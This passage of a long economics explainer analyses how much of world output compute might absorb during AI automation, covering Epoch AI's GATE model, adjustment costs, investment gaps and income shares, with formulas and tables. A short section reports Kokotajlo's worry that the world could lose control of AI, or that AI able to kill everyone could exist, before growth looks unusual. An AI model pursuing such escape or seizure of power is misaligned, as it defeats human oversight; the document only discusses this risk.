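This calculation assumes little depreciation, but chips depreciate quickly. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year and other capital loses 5%, the necessary saving rate rises to about a third, though falling chip prices would lower it again. The investment would also have to go largely into AI. Growth in the model is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers, which is 14% of output at a saving rate of 20%. The four largest buyers of data centres now spend 0.58% of GWP. So in this argument, explosive growth raises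 the compute budget, but it also requires compute's share of output to rise greatly first.

Sceptics mostly point to bottlenecks. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the economist William Baumol's observation that the sector with the slowest progress can hold back the whole economy. Its example is an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings, where AI speeds up the writing. People soon have all the opinion pieces they want, and further progress depends on construction. A negative ρ already represents this problem, so the disagreement is about its size. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a study by Aghion and colleagues, which shows that growth can stay limited even with nearly complete automation. They also cite a review by Trammell and Korinek, in which outcomes range from moderate acceleration to output approaching infinity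 in finite time.

Evidence from past automation suggests that gains arrive slowly. In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied key sectors of the American economy and found that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Most of the benefit of automating a task came later, as the machine kept improving. In the production function above, a machine that starts level with people and improves 3 percentage points a year faster takes 77 years to become ten times as productive as they are. Total output would stay near the lower bound for decades. If AI's output on each task doubled every year, it would be ten times as high in a little over three years, and total output would soon approach the upper bound. Past automation is a good guide to AI only if AI workers improve and multiply about as slowly as earlier machines did.

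Recent work has also examined whether physical capital would hold growth back. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* examines how fast factories, mines and power plants could reproduce themselves in an economy that has already automated human labour. It uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, from the same series, concludes that the economy could grow to many times its present size within a decade of full automation, even with today's production techniques. Growth of 30% a year for ten years would make it about 14 times as large.

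Tables of what industries buy today may miss shortages that appear only after a large expansion. One reader of the first post estimated that getting the world's current output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, while acknowledging that higher prices would make people use less. A commenter on the *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* similarly suggested that a rapid expansion of robotics could create temporary shortages of parts that had never been scarce. These shortages could keep growth well below its eventual rate during the years when AI companies most want to expand.

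### Does output lag behind capability?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to using GWP to measure AI progress. Before AI can speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. AI might gain political power or transform AI research in much less time, and governments might keep the best systems off the market. The world could then lose control of AI before economic growth looks unusual. He cites the European empires as a precedent, because they made most of their conquests before growth in world output accelerated.

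One reply is that the world total doesn't show what happens in the leading countries, where growth would accelerate first. Kokotajlo agrees that those countries' output is a better indicator, and that the share prices of AI companies are better still, but thinks the timing problem remains. The *Takeoff speeds report* defends output as a measure of AI's impact because output is correlated with military power and technological progress. It accepts that economic signs may come long after dangerous capabilities, so it relies mainly on what AI could do.

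Davidson expects shorter delays in deploying AI in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because those uses face fewer regulations and don't depend on customers who may distrust AI. But he concedes much of Kokotajlo's point, and thinks AI capable of killing everyone could plausibly exist before AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to GWP.

A lag in adopting AI weakens the output loop most, because higher output can't fund larger training runs until output has grown. The research loop is less affected because it needs only a few laboratories and chip designers to adopt AI. The share of output spent on compute can also rise on expectations alone, as it did between 2025 and 2026.

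### Data centres in the growth figures

Some of AI's effect on GDP does not come from automation. GDP includes investment, so building a data centre adds to it whether or not the data centre is ever used.

The four companies' spending is set to rise by $335 billion in 2026, which is 0.28% of the previous year's GWP. If all of it were additional production, it would account for about a tenth of the 2.6% real growth that the IMF projected for the world. The actual contribution from these companies is probably smaller, because part of the increase reflects dearer components and some of the workers and materials would otherwise have built something else. (Other companies' data centres, and the power plants and chip factories that supply them, would add to it.)

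National figures need more care because GDP subtracts imports. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise by $1 billion, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP until someone installs or uses the servers. World output includes the shipment once, wherever the factory is.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If the four companies spent $745 billion again in 2027, their direct contribution to growth would be zero. If they cut spending back to its 2025 level of $410 billion, they would subtract about a quarter of a percentage point from growth, even if their AI systems were automating more work. A productivity gain, by contrast, lasts as long as businesses keep using the system that produced it.

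A data centre that costs $100 billion, lasts four years and lets the economy produce an extra $20 billion a year would raise GDP in each of those years. But it would also lose $25 billion of its value a year, which GDP doesn't subtract, so the world would be $5 billion a year worse off. If the extra output were instead $40 billion a year and running costs were zero, the project would be clearly worthwhile, but it would add little to the compute budget at first. At today's compute share of 0.58% of world output, that $40 billion would support only about $230 million a year of additional compute spending.

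## How much would investors spend if they foresaw automation?

According to the default result of *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, investors who knew that AI would eventually automate all work should already be putting about a quarter of world output into it. GATE calculates the share of output spent on compute, while the Full Takeoff Model fixes that share's growth and ceiling in advance. Real spending is about half a percent of gross world product (GWP). Either investors are passing up an enormous opportunity, or they couldn't keep enough of the gains to make it worthwhile, or the model is wrong.

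### The planner's problem

The model contains no companies or investors. One imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides each year's output among five uses:

output = consumption + ordinary capital + compute + hardware research + software research

The planner also divides the world's compute between training AI models and running them. It aims to maximize an average household's well-being over time, counting each year 5% less than the one before.

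The well-being from consuming an amount c in a year is (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), where η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. At the default η of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 63% less to someone whose consumption has doubled. The planner will therefore take money from people today to benefit much richer people later only if the return is very high.

No formula gives the best plan, so a computer starts with a guess and adjusts it until well-being stops rising. The plan consists of about 800 numbers, five for each of 160 years. The model has more than forty inputs, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the search can go wrong for some input values.

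### How spending becomes compute

Effective compute is the stock of physical compute, Q, multiplied by software efficiency, S. The stock changes each year by:

change in Q = i × H − 0.3 × Q

H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, and i is the planner's spending on chips minus the extra cost of building quickly. The last term is the 30% of the stock that fails or becomes obsolete each year. Better software improves every existing chip at once, while better hardware improves only the chips bought afterward.

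Research raises both H and S. The equation for hardware is:

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × remaining room

R is research spending, and θ (theta) is a constant that makes growth start at its estimated 2025 rate, 27.5% a year. φ (phi) sets how much harder progress becomes as hardware improves. λ (lambda) sets how much extra spending speeds up progress. At its low default of 0.14, doubling research spending makes progress only 10% faster, and a hundredfold increase makes it not quite twice as fast.

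The "remaining room" factor falls from 1 to 0 as hardware approaches its physical limit, with the distance measured in orders of magnitude. By default, hardware can become 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025 and software 10,000 times. Once software is 100 times as efficient, it has used up two of its four orders of magnitude, so the factor halves its growth.

Building chips quickly costs extra because factories, equipment and skilled staff are scarce. Economists call these extra costs adjustment costs. Suppose the planner adds a fraction x of the existing stock in one year. The price, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at normal prices, is:

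[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a)

The default for *a* is 2 years, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory. χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise and defaults to 4. The table gives the average price of the added compute, relative to its normal price.

| Compute added in a year, relative to the existing stock | χ = 3 | χ = 4 (default) | χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (enough to replace losses) | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
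| 100% | 4.3 times | 10 times | 24 times |
| 200% | 10 times | 39 times | 156 times |

Epoch AI considers values of χ from 3 to 5 plausible, mainly because chips should be harder to scale up than ordinary capital, for which it uses 2. (The documentation also gives an example with χ = 2 in which investors lose about 70% of their money to adjustment costs. Its own formula gives 27%.)

Because of these costs, most of a very large compute budget in this model pays for expanding quickly, so spending a larger share of output on compute doesn't bring a proportional increase in new compute. If the planner is already adding 100% of the compute stock each year and then spends 100 times as much, the default formula gives only 4.2 times as much new compute, and FLOP per dollar in the spending identity would fall 24-fold.

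### How compute becomes output

A larger training run lets AI do more tasks. The fraction of tasks that AI can do, f, starts at about 10% and stays there until effective training compute, C, passes a threshold C₀. It then rises to 100% at a second level, C₁:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C/C₀) / log(C₁/C₀)

The default for C₁ is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, a central estimate from Cotra's biological anchors. C₀ is about 10^30.5, so each tenfold increase in C automates another 15% of tasks.

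C includes a bonus for letting a model compute for longer on a hard problem, which can substitute for up to about 300 times as much training. Automation can therefore start to spread after a training run of roughly 10^28 effective FLOP, 200 times the largest run at the start of the simulation. But a task that would ordinarily need a training run ten times as large then takes 100 times as much compute to perform. A larger training run reduces the compute needed for such tasks and makes new ones possible.

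Compute that isn't used for training is used to run "digital workers". Matching one person takes 10^15 effective FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The higher figure is about 30 times an estimate of what the human brain does in a year. The model starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, which would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, or 10,000 on the hardest if AI could already do it.

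Output then depends on effective labour E, ordinary capital K and a constant A for all other technology:

output = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

E combines human and digital work on all tasks, using the same kind of function as the Full Takeoff Model. The default ρ is −0.65, so a shortage of human work on some tasks limits output slightly more than at Davidson's −0.5. In *GATE*, unlike in his model, more labour can raise output without limit even if nobody builds more machines. Digital workers can also do physical tasks without robots.

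### A quarter of world output

In the default scenario of *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, AI investment immediately takes up 20% of world output. In June, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital goods that year, about a sixtieth as much. Their planned spending for 2026 is 0.58% of world output, about a fortieth of the optimal share for 2025.

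The spending comes years before most of the benefits. The planner knows that AI will eventually do all work, and Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Bringing forward the date when AI can do their jobs is worth a great deal. The planner also starts early because adjustment costs make a steady build-up much cheaper than a sudden one.

By Epoch AI's figures, world saving is about 27% of GWP, and replacing worn-out buildings and machines takes about the same amount. Doing that while also spending 24% of GWP on AI would use about half of all output, and consumption would have to fall by about a third. The planner avoids part of that fall by moving investment from ordinary capital to compute.

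Growth in the default scenario reaches 23% in 2027. It can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do roughly 50% to 70%. The 23% figure startled the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. But comparing that figure with actual growth does not reliably test the model, because the figure depends on trillions of dollars of investment that never happened.

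Potlogea and Ho then made the scenario more cautious in three ways. Investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, returns to research were much lower, and workers whose tasks AI took over found no other work. Growth was still 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% around full automation.

### What would change the result?

In Epoch AI's experience, the inputs that matter most are how much compute full automation requires, how early partial automation begins, and how large the returns to research are. Epoch AI planned a full sensitivity analysis for a later release, but the equations already show how some of the inputs affect the results.

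The first effect to consider is substitution. If AI can do a fraction x of tasks, with ordinary capital fixed and digital workers unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − x))^(0.65 × (1 − 1/ρ)). The table uses the lowest and highest values of ρ that Epoch considers plausible.

| Tasks automated | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.65 (default) | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
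| 50% | 15 times | 3.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 75% | 223 times | 9.8 times | 2.9 times |

With strong bottlenecks, automating half of all tasks raises output by at most 70%, about as much as three years of 20% growth. Yet Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a large acceleration. This is probably because heavy spending makes automation arrive quickly, and even a 70% gain means very fast growth if it arrives within three years. A stricter ρ should also reduce the optimal investment, because partial automation earns less, but it doesn't reduce the reward for automating the last tasks.

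Higher adjustment costs could raise or lower the compute share, because they make each chip more expensive but lead the planner to buy fewer. They more clearly slow growth, because having less compute delays automation.

The compute needed for full automation is the least certain of these inputs, with a plausible range from 10^33 to 10^41 effective FLOP. If the other defaults stay the same, each tenfold increase in training compute automates 22% of tasks at the low end of that range and 11% at the high end. At the high end, automation also starts to spread only after a training run about 100 times as large as in the default case. The planner would then wait longer for a return and have less reason to spend a quarter of output at once.

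### Why do real investors spend so much less?

Uncertainty about automation explains part of the gap. The planner knows exactly how much compute each step will take, while real investors don't know whether full automation is possible. When Potlogea and Ho included the 50% chance that AI would stall at 30% of tasks, and also made research less rewarding, the initial investment fell from 24% to about 15% of GWP, which is still 26 times the four companies' share for 2026.

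This test probably understates the effect of uncertainty. The planner is unsure only how far automation can go, and knows how much compute each step towards that limit takes. A real investor facing the range from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP can't tell whether a trillion dollars of chips will automate half the economy or almost nothing. Many investors would also put the chance of full automation well below 50%.

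A second possible explanation is that investors can't keep the profits. If one company discovers a better algorithm, its rivals soon learn from it, so the company invests less in research than would be best for everyone. The "R&D wedge" represents this by dividing research spending by a number ξ (xi) when the planner works out what the spending will achieve. With ξ = 10, a company that spends $10 billion on research expects to achieve only what $1 billion would. Epoch AI acknowledges that this method is crude, because it reduces the benefits to society along with those to the company.

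Even a wedge of 10 barely changed the initial investment, but the wedge applies only to research on hardware and software. Most of the early money presumably goes into chips, since extra research spending has so little effect in this model. The planner still counts all the benefits of those chips, which real companies can't do. A trained AI model is like a research result in that it is very expensive to make and costs almost nothing to copy. If several developers train similar models, competition may keep any of them from recovering the cost of training. A wedge on training might therefore reduce investment much more than the wedge on research did.

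Competition can also make companies spend too much. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub points out that firms in a winner-take-all market may overinvest early to secure a future monopoly. The Bank for International Settlements working paper on AI investment describes a similar race. With so much to gain, the race should push actual spending up towards the planner's level, which makes the gap between the two harder to explain unless competition also destroys profits.

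Finance matters because the planner can move money from consumption to chips, while a company has to persuade lenders or shareholders to fund them. Potlogea and Ho suggest further reasons, including fear of future regulation or special taxes on AI profits, doubts about the cost of automating physical work, and a tendency to follow the crowd or assume the future will resemble the past. They don't know which reason matters most. They still conclude that the world is probably investing too little in AI and that people who warn of a bubble may be wrong.

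That conclusion depends on the model being roughly right, and its starting point gives a reason for doubt. *GATE* begins with the compute the world actually had, and spending then jumps more than a hundredfold in the first year. The model doesn't explain why earlier investors had built so little. They may have been short-sighted, or they may have known about obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho accept the second possibility. In the model, businesses start using AI as soon as it is profitable, and AI can do the work in factories and hospitals without robots. Both assumptions bring returns forward and overstate the value of early spending.

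The planner's best plan may not be best for society either. Golub notes that the calculation leaves out the harm AI could do, such as helping people make biological weapons or causing political instability. Companies ignore much of that harm too, so he thinks slower development might be better for society. Potlogea and Ho agree that such harms should count against their case for more investment.

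In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the reviewer Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, makes the opposite criticism. He argues that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people, and AI that could speed up the building of chip factories. Even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than what he expects. If he is right, the returns to early investment are higher still, and the low level of actual spending is even more puzzling. But he also notes that the planner sets aside no compute for experiments, and accounting for them would lower those returns. Research, experiments and unreleased models took up to 64% of OpenAI's compute bill in 2024. A planner who needed that much for experiments would have far less left for training and digital workers.

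Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism from both sides is a reason to avoid extreme confidence in either direction. That is reasonable for growth, where some objections would raise the estimate and others would lower it. The reply is less helpful for investment, because the model's figure is about forty times what companies spend, and it isn't more believable just because some critics would raise it further.

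### When would an extra 1% of output pay?

How much investors would spend depends heavily on the chance of automation and on who gets the benefits, as a small calculation shows. Suppose investors spend an extra 1% of this year's GWP, about $1.3 trillion, on compute. The spending brings full automation forward by m years if full automation is possible, and otherwise the money is lost.

Let full automation be worth 45% of GWP a year, which is Epoch's $50 trillion wage bill as a share of the model's $110 trillion economy. Assume that it is ten years away, that GWP grows at 3% until then, and that investors want a 10% yearly return. One year of full automation is then worth 45% × (1.03/1.10)^10, or about 23.5% of today's GWP. The investment breaks even when:

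chance of automation × share of gains captured × m × 23.5% = 1%

The table shows what share of the gains investors would need to keep.

| Chance that full automation is possible | Brought forward by 1 month | By 3 months | By 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | impossible | impossible | 42% |
| 25% | impossible | 68% | 17% |
| 50% | impossible | 34% | 8% |
| 100% | 51% | 17% | 4% |

A planner who counts all the gains to society would invest an extra $1.3 trillion for a three-month head start if the chance of automation were at least 17%. A group of companies that expected to keep 10% of the gains would refuse to, even if they were certain of automation, because they would need a head start of just over five months to justify the investment.

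Patience matters too. If investors wanted only a 5% return, the planner's threshold would fall from 17% to 11%.

An extra 1% of world output, on top of today's 0.58%, would make compute spending 2.7 times as large. If the world were already adding 100% of its compute stock each year, the extra spending would raise that to 142% under the model's default adjustment costs. After losses, the stock at the end of the year would be 25% larger than otherwise, a head start of about five months at that pace of growth.

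Most of that lead would disappear before it mattered. If 30% of chips fail or become obsolete each year, only about 3% of those bought today will be in use in ten years. Extra spending now can bring distant automation forward only if it leaves something lasting, such as more chip factories or better algorithms. In *GATE*, part of the lead does last, because a larger stock makes later expansion cheaper. The case for spending more now is therefore much stronger if automation is two or three years away than if it is ten.

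The example is too pessimistic in counting the money as lost if full automation proves impossible. Data centres earn money from ordinary AI services in the meantime, and companies may well build them for that income alone. The example's estimate of the gain is also conservative, since full automation could raise output far above today's wage bill. However, it ignores the cost of running the AI systems.

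### What does actual spending suggest that investors believe?

One can also infer what companies expect from what they spend. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will rise from $381 billion in 2025 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027. They then ask what would make that spending worthwhile.

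Wachter and Wachter estimate a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, far more than economists' estimates based on how many tasks AI can improve. The companies' longer-term plans suggest they also see a chance of further booms. Wachter and Wachter model this as a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years, which gives total extra growth of between 5 and 58 percentage points by 2030.

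In the model, the best amount of AI capital is proportional to [(1 − p) + p × b^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)), where p is the chance of a boom next year, b is its size and α is capital's share of income. If α is one third and b is 2.7, a 10% chance of a boom justifies 14% more capital than no chance, a 50% chance justifies 78% more, and certainty justifies 2.7 times as much.

These responses are tiny compared with the fortyfold increase that *GATE* implies. One reason is that a boom in Wachter and Wachter's model arrives by luck, so a company can wait for it and build most of its data centres afterwards. The planner in *GATE* has to invest first, because automation arrives only after someone has paid for the compute. A single company is somewhere in between. Its spending may speed up automation, but the company can also let rivals pay for the early training runs and buy chips once the profits are clear.

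The weakness of the reverse argument is that it assumes the companies are investing sensibly. If they are caught in a race or have misjudged demand, their budgets overstate the coming productivity gains. The 2027 figure is also an estimate by Wachter and Wachter, since none of the five companies had issued formal guidance for that year. Still, today's spending seems too high for companies that expect AI to add only a percentage point or two to output over a decade, and too low for companies that are confident of full automation within a few years, unless they expect to keep very little of its value.

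## What share would compute take once most work is automated?

Once AI does most of the world's work, compute could take more than half of world output or less than 2%. The share depends mainly on whether people still do some essential work and on how cheap AI labour becomes. It also depends on how one defines compute's share.

Compute's income share is the annual rent on AI chips divided by gross world product (GWP), counting companies that own their chips as renting them to themselves. The compute share, measured here by purchases, and the training share are based on spending instead. Economists who write about automation mostly discuss income shares, but forecasting training runs requires the other two.

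### The wage-bill argument

Davidson estimates that workers earn about 60% of world output, while the figures in Potlogea and Ho imply about 45%. Based on world output in 2026, workers therefore earn $58 trillion to $77 trillion a year, roughly 80 to 100 times what the four largest data-centre builders plan to spend. If AI did all this work at the same price, its owners would collect all of that money.

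Erdil and Besiroglu build this idea into one of their growth models. Output is proportional to L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L counts people and AI workers together and K is ordinary capital. People and AI workers together earn 70% of output, however many there are. If there are nine AI workers for every person, each as productive as a person, AI earns nine tenths of that share, or 63% of output.

When AI first takes over a task, the wages previously paid for it are a good guide to what a business will spend, because the business switches once AI becomes slightly cheaper than its employees. Some of that money goes to electricity suppliers, robot makers and the AI developer as profit, and the rest goes to the owners of the chips.

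But AI labour keeps getting cheaper after the switch, and total spending on it may then fall. If AI does all the work and initially earns 60% of output, machines and buildings earn the other 40%. At Davidson's elasticity of substitution of two thirds, AI's share falls to 10% once its labour is about 2,500 times cheaper relative to machines. That would take about ten years if hardware and software each improved at 40% a year, as in Davidson's worked example. On these assumptions, the 10% ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model is far too low just after full automation and about right a decade later. AI would probably make machines cheaper too, which would slow the fall in AI's share.

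### Does abundant compute earn more or less?

To see what abundance does to income, suppose an economy combines compute, C, with a single input, B, that stands for everything else:

Y = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × B^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In a competitive market, a unit of compute earns the output that one more unit would add, which is a × (C/Y)^(ρ−1). Multiplying by C and dividing by Y gives:

compute's income share = a × (C/Y)^ρ

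Let C, B and Y all start at 1 and let a be 10%, so compute starts with a tenth of all income. The table shows what happens when only compute grows.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Income share after a 100-fold rise in compute | Output | Income share after a 10,000-fold rise | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.1% | 1.2 times | 0.1% | 1.2 times |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1.6 times | 10% | 2.5 times |
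| 0.5 | 2 | 53% | 3.6 times | 92% | 119 times |

In the first row, compute increases 100-fold, but the rent on each unit falls about 750-fold because the other input limits production. In the last row, compute can substitute for the other input, so businesses keep finding uses for more of it and the rent falls only slowly.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulated an economy whose information capital (computers, software and the like) improves by 10% a year, and showed that a small difference in the elasticity of substitution can greatly change the outcome. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds any historical rate after about 70 years and keeps accelerating, while capital's share of income approaches 100%. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital's share shrinks towards zero and further improvements eventually have no effect on the economy.

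The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* both use a negative ρ. This would put compute in the first row if AI did only a fixed set of tasks, but in both models the set of tasks AI can do grows.

### Automation against falling prices

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe a race between automation, which gives capital more kinds of work, and falling prices, which reduce what it earns from each kind. Their model covers all capital. With AI workers in its place, their equation becomes:

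AI's income / people's income = (x / (1 − x))^(1−ρ) × (C/L)^ρ

Here x is the automated fraction and C/L is the number of AI workers per person. The table uses ρ = −0.5 and shows AI's share of the total paid for human and AI work.

| Tasks automated | 100 AI workers per person | 10,000 per person | 1 million per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 21% | 3% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

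If 90% of tasks are automated, compute's share of spending depends heavily on how many AI workers there are. With a million per person, the automated tasks cost almost nothing, and nearly all the money goes to people doing the remaining 10%. This is Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth absorb a growing share of spending.

At this value of ρ, AI's share stays constant if the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks doubles each time the number of AI workers per person grows eightfold. If that number doubles every year, the ratio has to double every three years to keep the share constant, which would take automation from 50% to 90% of tasks in about nine and a half years. Davidson's best-guess takeoff is faster, so compute's share would probably rise during it.

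Aghion and colleagues model a case where a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Automation approaches 100%, yet capital's share of income settles at about a third. People do fewer and fewer tasks, but those tasks are essential and expensive, so people still earn the other two thirds. The result depends on the assumed pace of automation, and they say economists don't know enough to predict whether the spread of automation or the expense of the remaining human work will have the larger effect on capital's share.

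Research on past automation tends to suggest that change will be slow. Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past economic growth to automation, according to a summary from Princeton (2026), but also find that automation can spread capital thinly over more tasks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until AI automates the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else.

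Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these weak links. He notes that Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, project output only 4% higher by 2040, whereas AI company leaders expect large effects within decades or even years. Compute's share depends largely on whether the last few percent of tasks resist automation for long. In the table, with a million AI workers per person, going from 90% to 99% automation matters much more than going from 50% to 90%.

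### Has cheaper computing raised its share so far?

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, according to Nordhaus. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, its share of the economy should have grown rapidly.

His data on the American capital stock don't show that. From 1990 to 2012, the quantity of computers grew much faster than output, but their share of the value of all private fixed assets fell from 0.7% to 0.5%. Software's share rose from 0.7% to 1.6%, so their combined share rose slightly. In consumer spending, by contrast, the share spent on information-processing equipment rose from about 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, which is consistent with an elasticity of 1.25. Across all consumer goods, however, spending tended to shift away from those whose prices fell fastest.

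Nordhaus also proposed seven tests for an approaching "economic singularity", defined as growth above 20% a year. Two were positive. Capital's share of American income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and information capital was becoming a larger part of the capital stock. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. The other positive test implied a date more than a century away.

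Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a newer version of these tests, updates its indicators every month. Its 1 July 2026 edition still found no decisive evidence of a transformation. However, the tests weren't designed to forecast new capabilities. Past computers could do only a limited set of tasks, so the evidence fits the first row of the substitution table. It is a weak guide to the effects of AI that can also do the work previously left to people.

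AI's own income share would be a more direct test. In a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose tracking it alongside the rental price of AI capital. They warn that national accounts can misclassify AI capital when companies use it through the cloud.

### What if compute can do everything?

Full automation changes the result because no scarce human task remains to limit output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find across a range of models that fully automating production would lower labour's share of income.

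Restrepo (2025) goes further in *We Won't be Missed*, arguing that compute's share of income would approach 100%. He assumes that a finite amount of compute is enough to do any given job, including physical jobs done through machines, and that the world's compute grows without limit. In his model, the economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and delivering goods, but it can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts.

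As long as people alone do some bottleneck task, it becomes scarcer relative to everything else and its price rises. Eventually it is worth moving compute into that task. After this has happened to every bottleneck, a person's work is worth only the compute it saves. If all work is bottleneck work, then:

compute's income share = compute / (compute + compute needed to replace everyone)

Compute's share of output approaches 100% because compute keeps growing and the human population doesn't. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but wages for that work can't rise above the cost of automating it, so it doesn't change the long-run result.

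Even with AI that can do every job, compute could take a long time to reach its long-run share of income. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ FLOP per second, and estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. Eight billion brains would then equal 8,000 to 8 million times the world's computers. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, compute's share of income with that stock of computers would be at most about 0.01%. The stock would have to double 13 to 23 times for the share to reach half, and another seven times for it to reach 99%. Algorithms more efficient than the brain would reduce the number of doublings needed.

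Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output quadruples while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, total pay doubles. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that when labour's share starts above a certain level, further automation raises wages while lowering the share. That level depends only on capital per worker. Restrepo also expects total pay to end up higher than before AI, because workers could always produce as much without AI as they did before it.

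In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute and labour are the only inputs that matter. A shortage of rare minerals might limit growth, for instance, and the minerals' owners would then collect income that Restrepo assigns to compute. People may also want certain things only from other people. Fans watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, so a faster robot is no substitute. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. If they insist on human carers and teachers, labour could keep a substantial share of income even when AI can technically do everything.

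### From income to investment

The world may spend less on new chips than existing chips earn. The two can be compared on a steady path, where the value of the compute stock, V, grows at the same rate, g, as output.

Each year, chips worth δV wear out, and falling chip prices take another πV off the value of the rest. To replace both losses and make V grow at rate g, the world has to invest (g + δ + π) × V. The owners must earn enough rent to cover the same losses and also pay interest at rate r, which comes to (r + δ + π) × V. Dividing the first by the second gives:

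investment share = income share × (g + δ + π) / (r + δ + π)

For assets that lose value quickly, δ + π is large compared with g and r, so the fraction is close to 1 and most of the rent pays for replacements.

The interest rate, r, should rise with the growth rate, g. With *GATE*'s settings for patience and for how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, r = 5% + 1.45 × g. The table gives investment as a fraction of income.

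| Asset | Yearly loss of value (δ + π) | 3% output growth | 30% output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 50% | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Other machinery | 10% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Buildings | 3% | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The 50% figure for chips assumes 25% wear and a 25% yearly fall in prices, but the rate at which prices fall could change a lot. Thompson and colleagues reproduce data in which quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. If AI chip prices fell 8% a year, investment would still be 85% of income at ordinary growth.

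Spending today is not on a steady path. If the value of the stock is growing at 60% a year, as the largest buyers' purchases are, then g in the numerator is 60%, and with a 10% interest rate, investment is about 1.8 times income. At that ratio, if the four companies spend 0.58% of GWP as planned, their chips and data centres have to earn about 0.3% of GWP a year to pay for themselves.

The formula can also give a large gap in the other direction. In Erdil and Besiroglu's scenario with 30% growth, AI workers earn 70% of output but the world invests only 14% of output in them. If wear is negligible, that implies a return of 150% a year. A return that high would give people a strong reason to save far more than the 20% of output the scenario assumes, and the extra investment would bring the two shares closer together.

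The formula also shows a weakness in the wage-bill argument, which is that chip owners have to spend most of their rent on new chips, while workers can spend their wages on food and housing. If compute earned 60% of output at 3% growth, about 54% of output would go into new compute. Ordinary investment would take another 27% if it stayed near its current world average, leaving only 19% for consumption, compared with 73% if there were no AI spending. At those shares, compute could take over the wage bill without reducing consumption only if automation also made output almost four times as large.

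### How much would still go into training?

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect that training will not shrink to almost nothing as AI spreads through the economy, even though customers pay for running models. As in *GATE*, a developer can train a model more and use less computation for each answer, or do the reverse. A saving on each answer is worth more when the model has more customers, so wider use also makes training more valuable.

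Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times as much training would cut inference tenfold. Making the change brings the total from 101 units down to 20, with 10 for each. More generally, let β orders of magnitude of extra training save α orders of magnitude of inference. At the cheapest combination, a small increase in training costs exactly as much as it saves, so β × training = α × inference, and:

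training's part of the total = α / (α + β)

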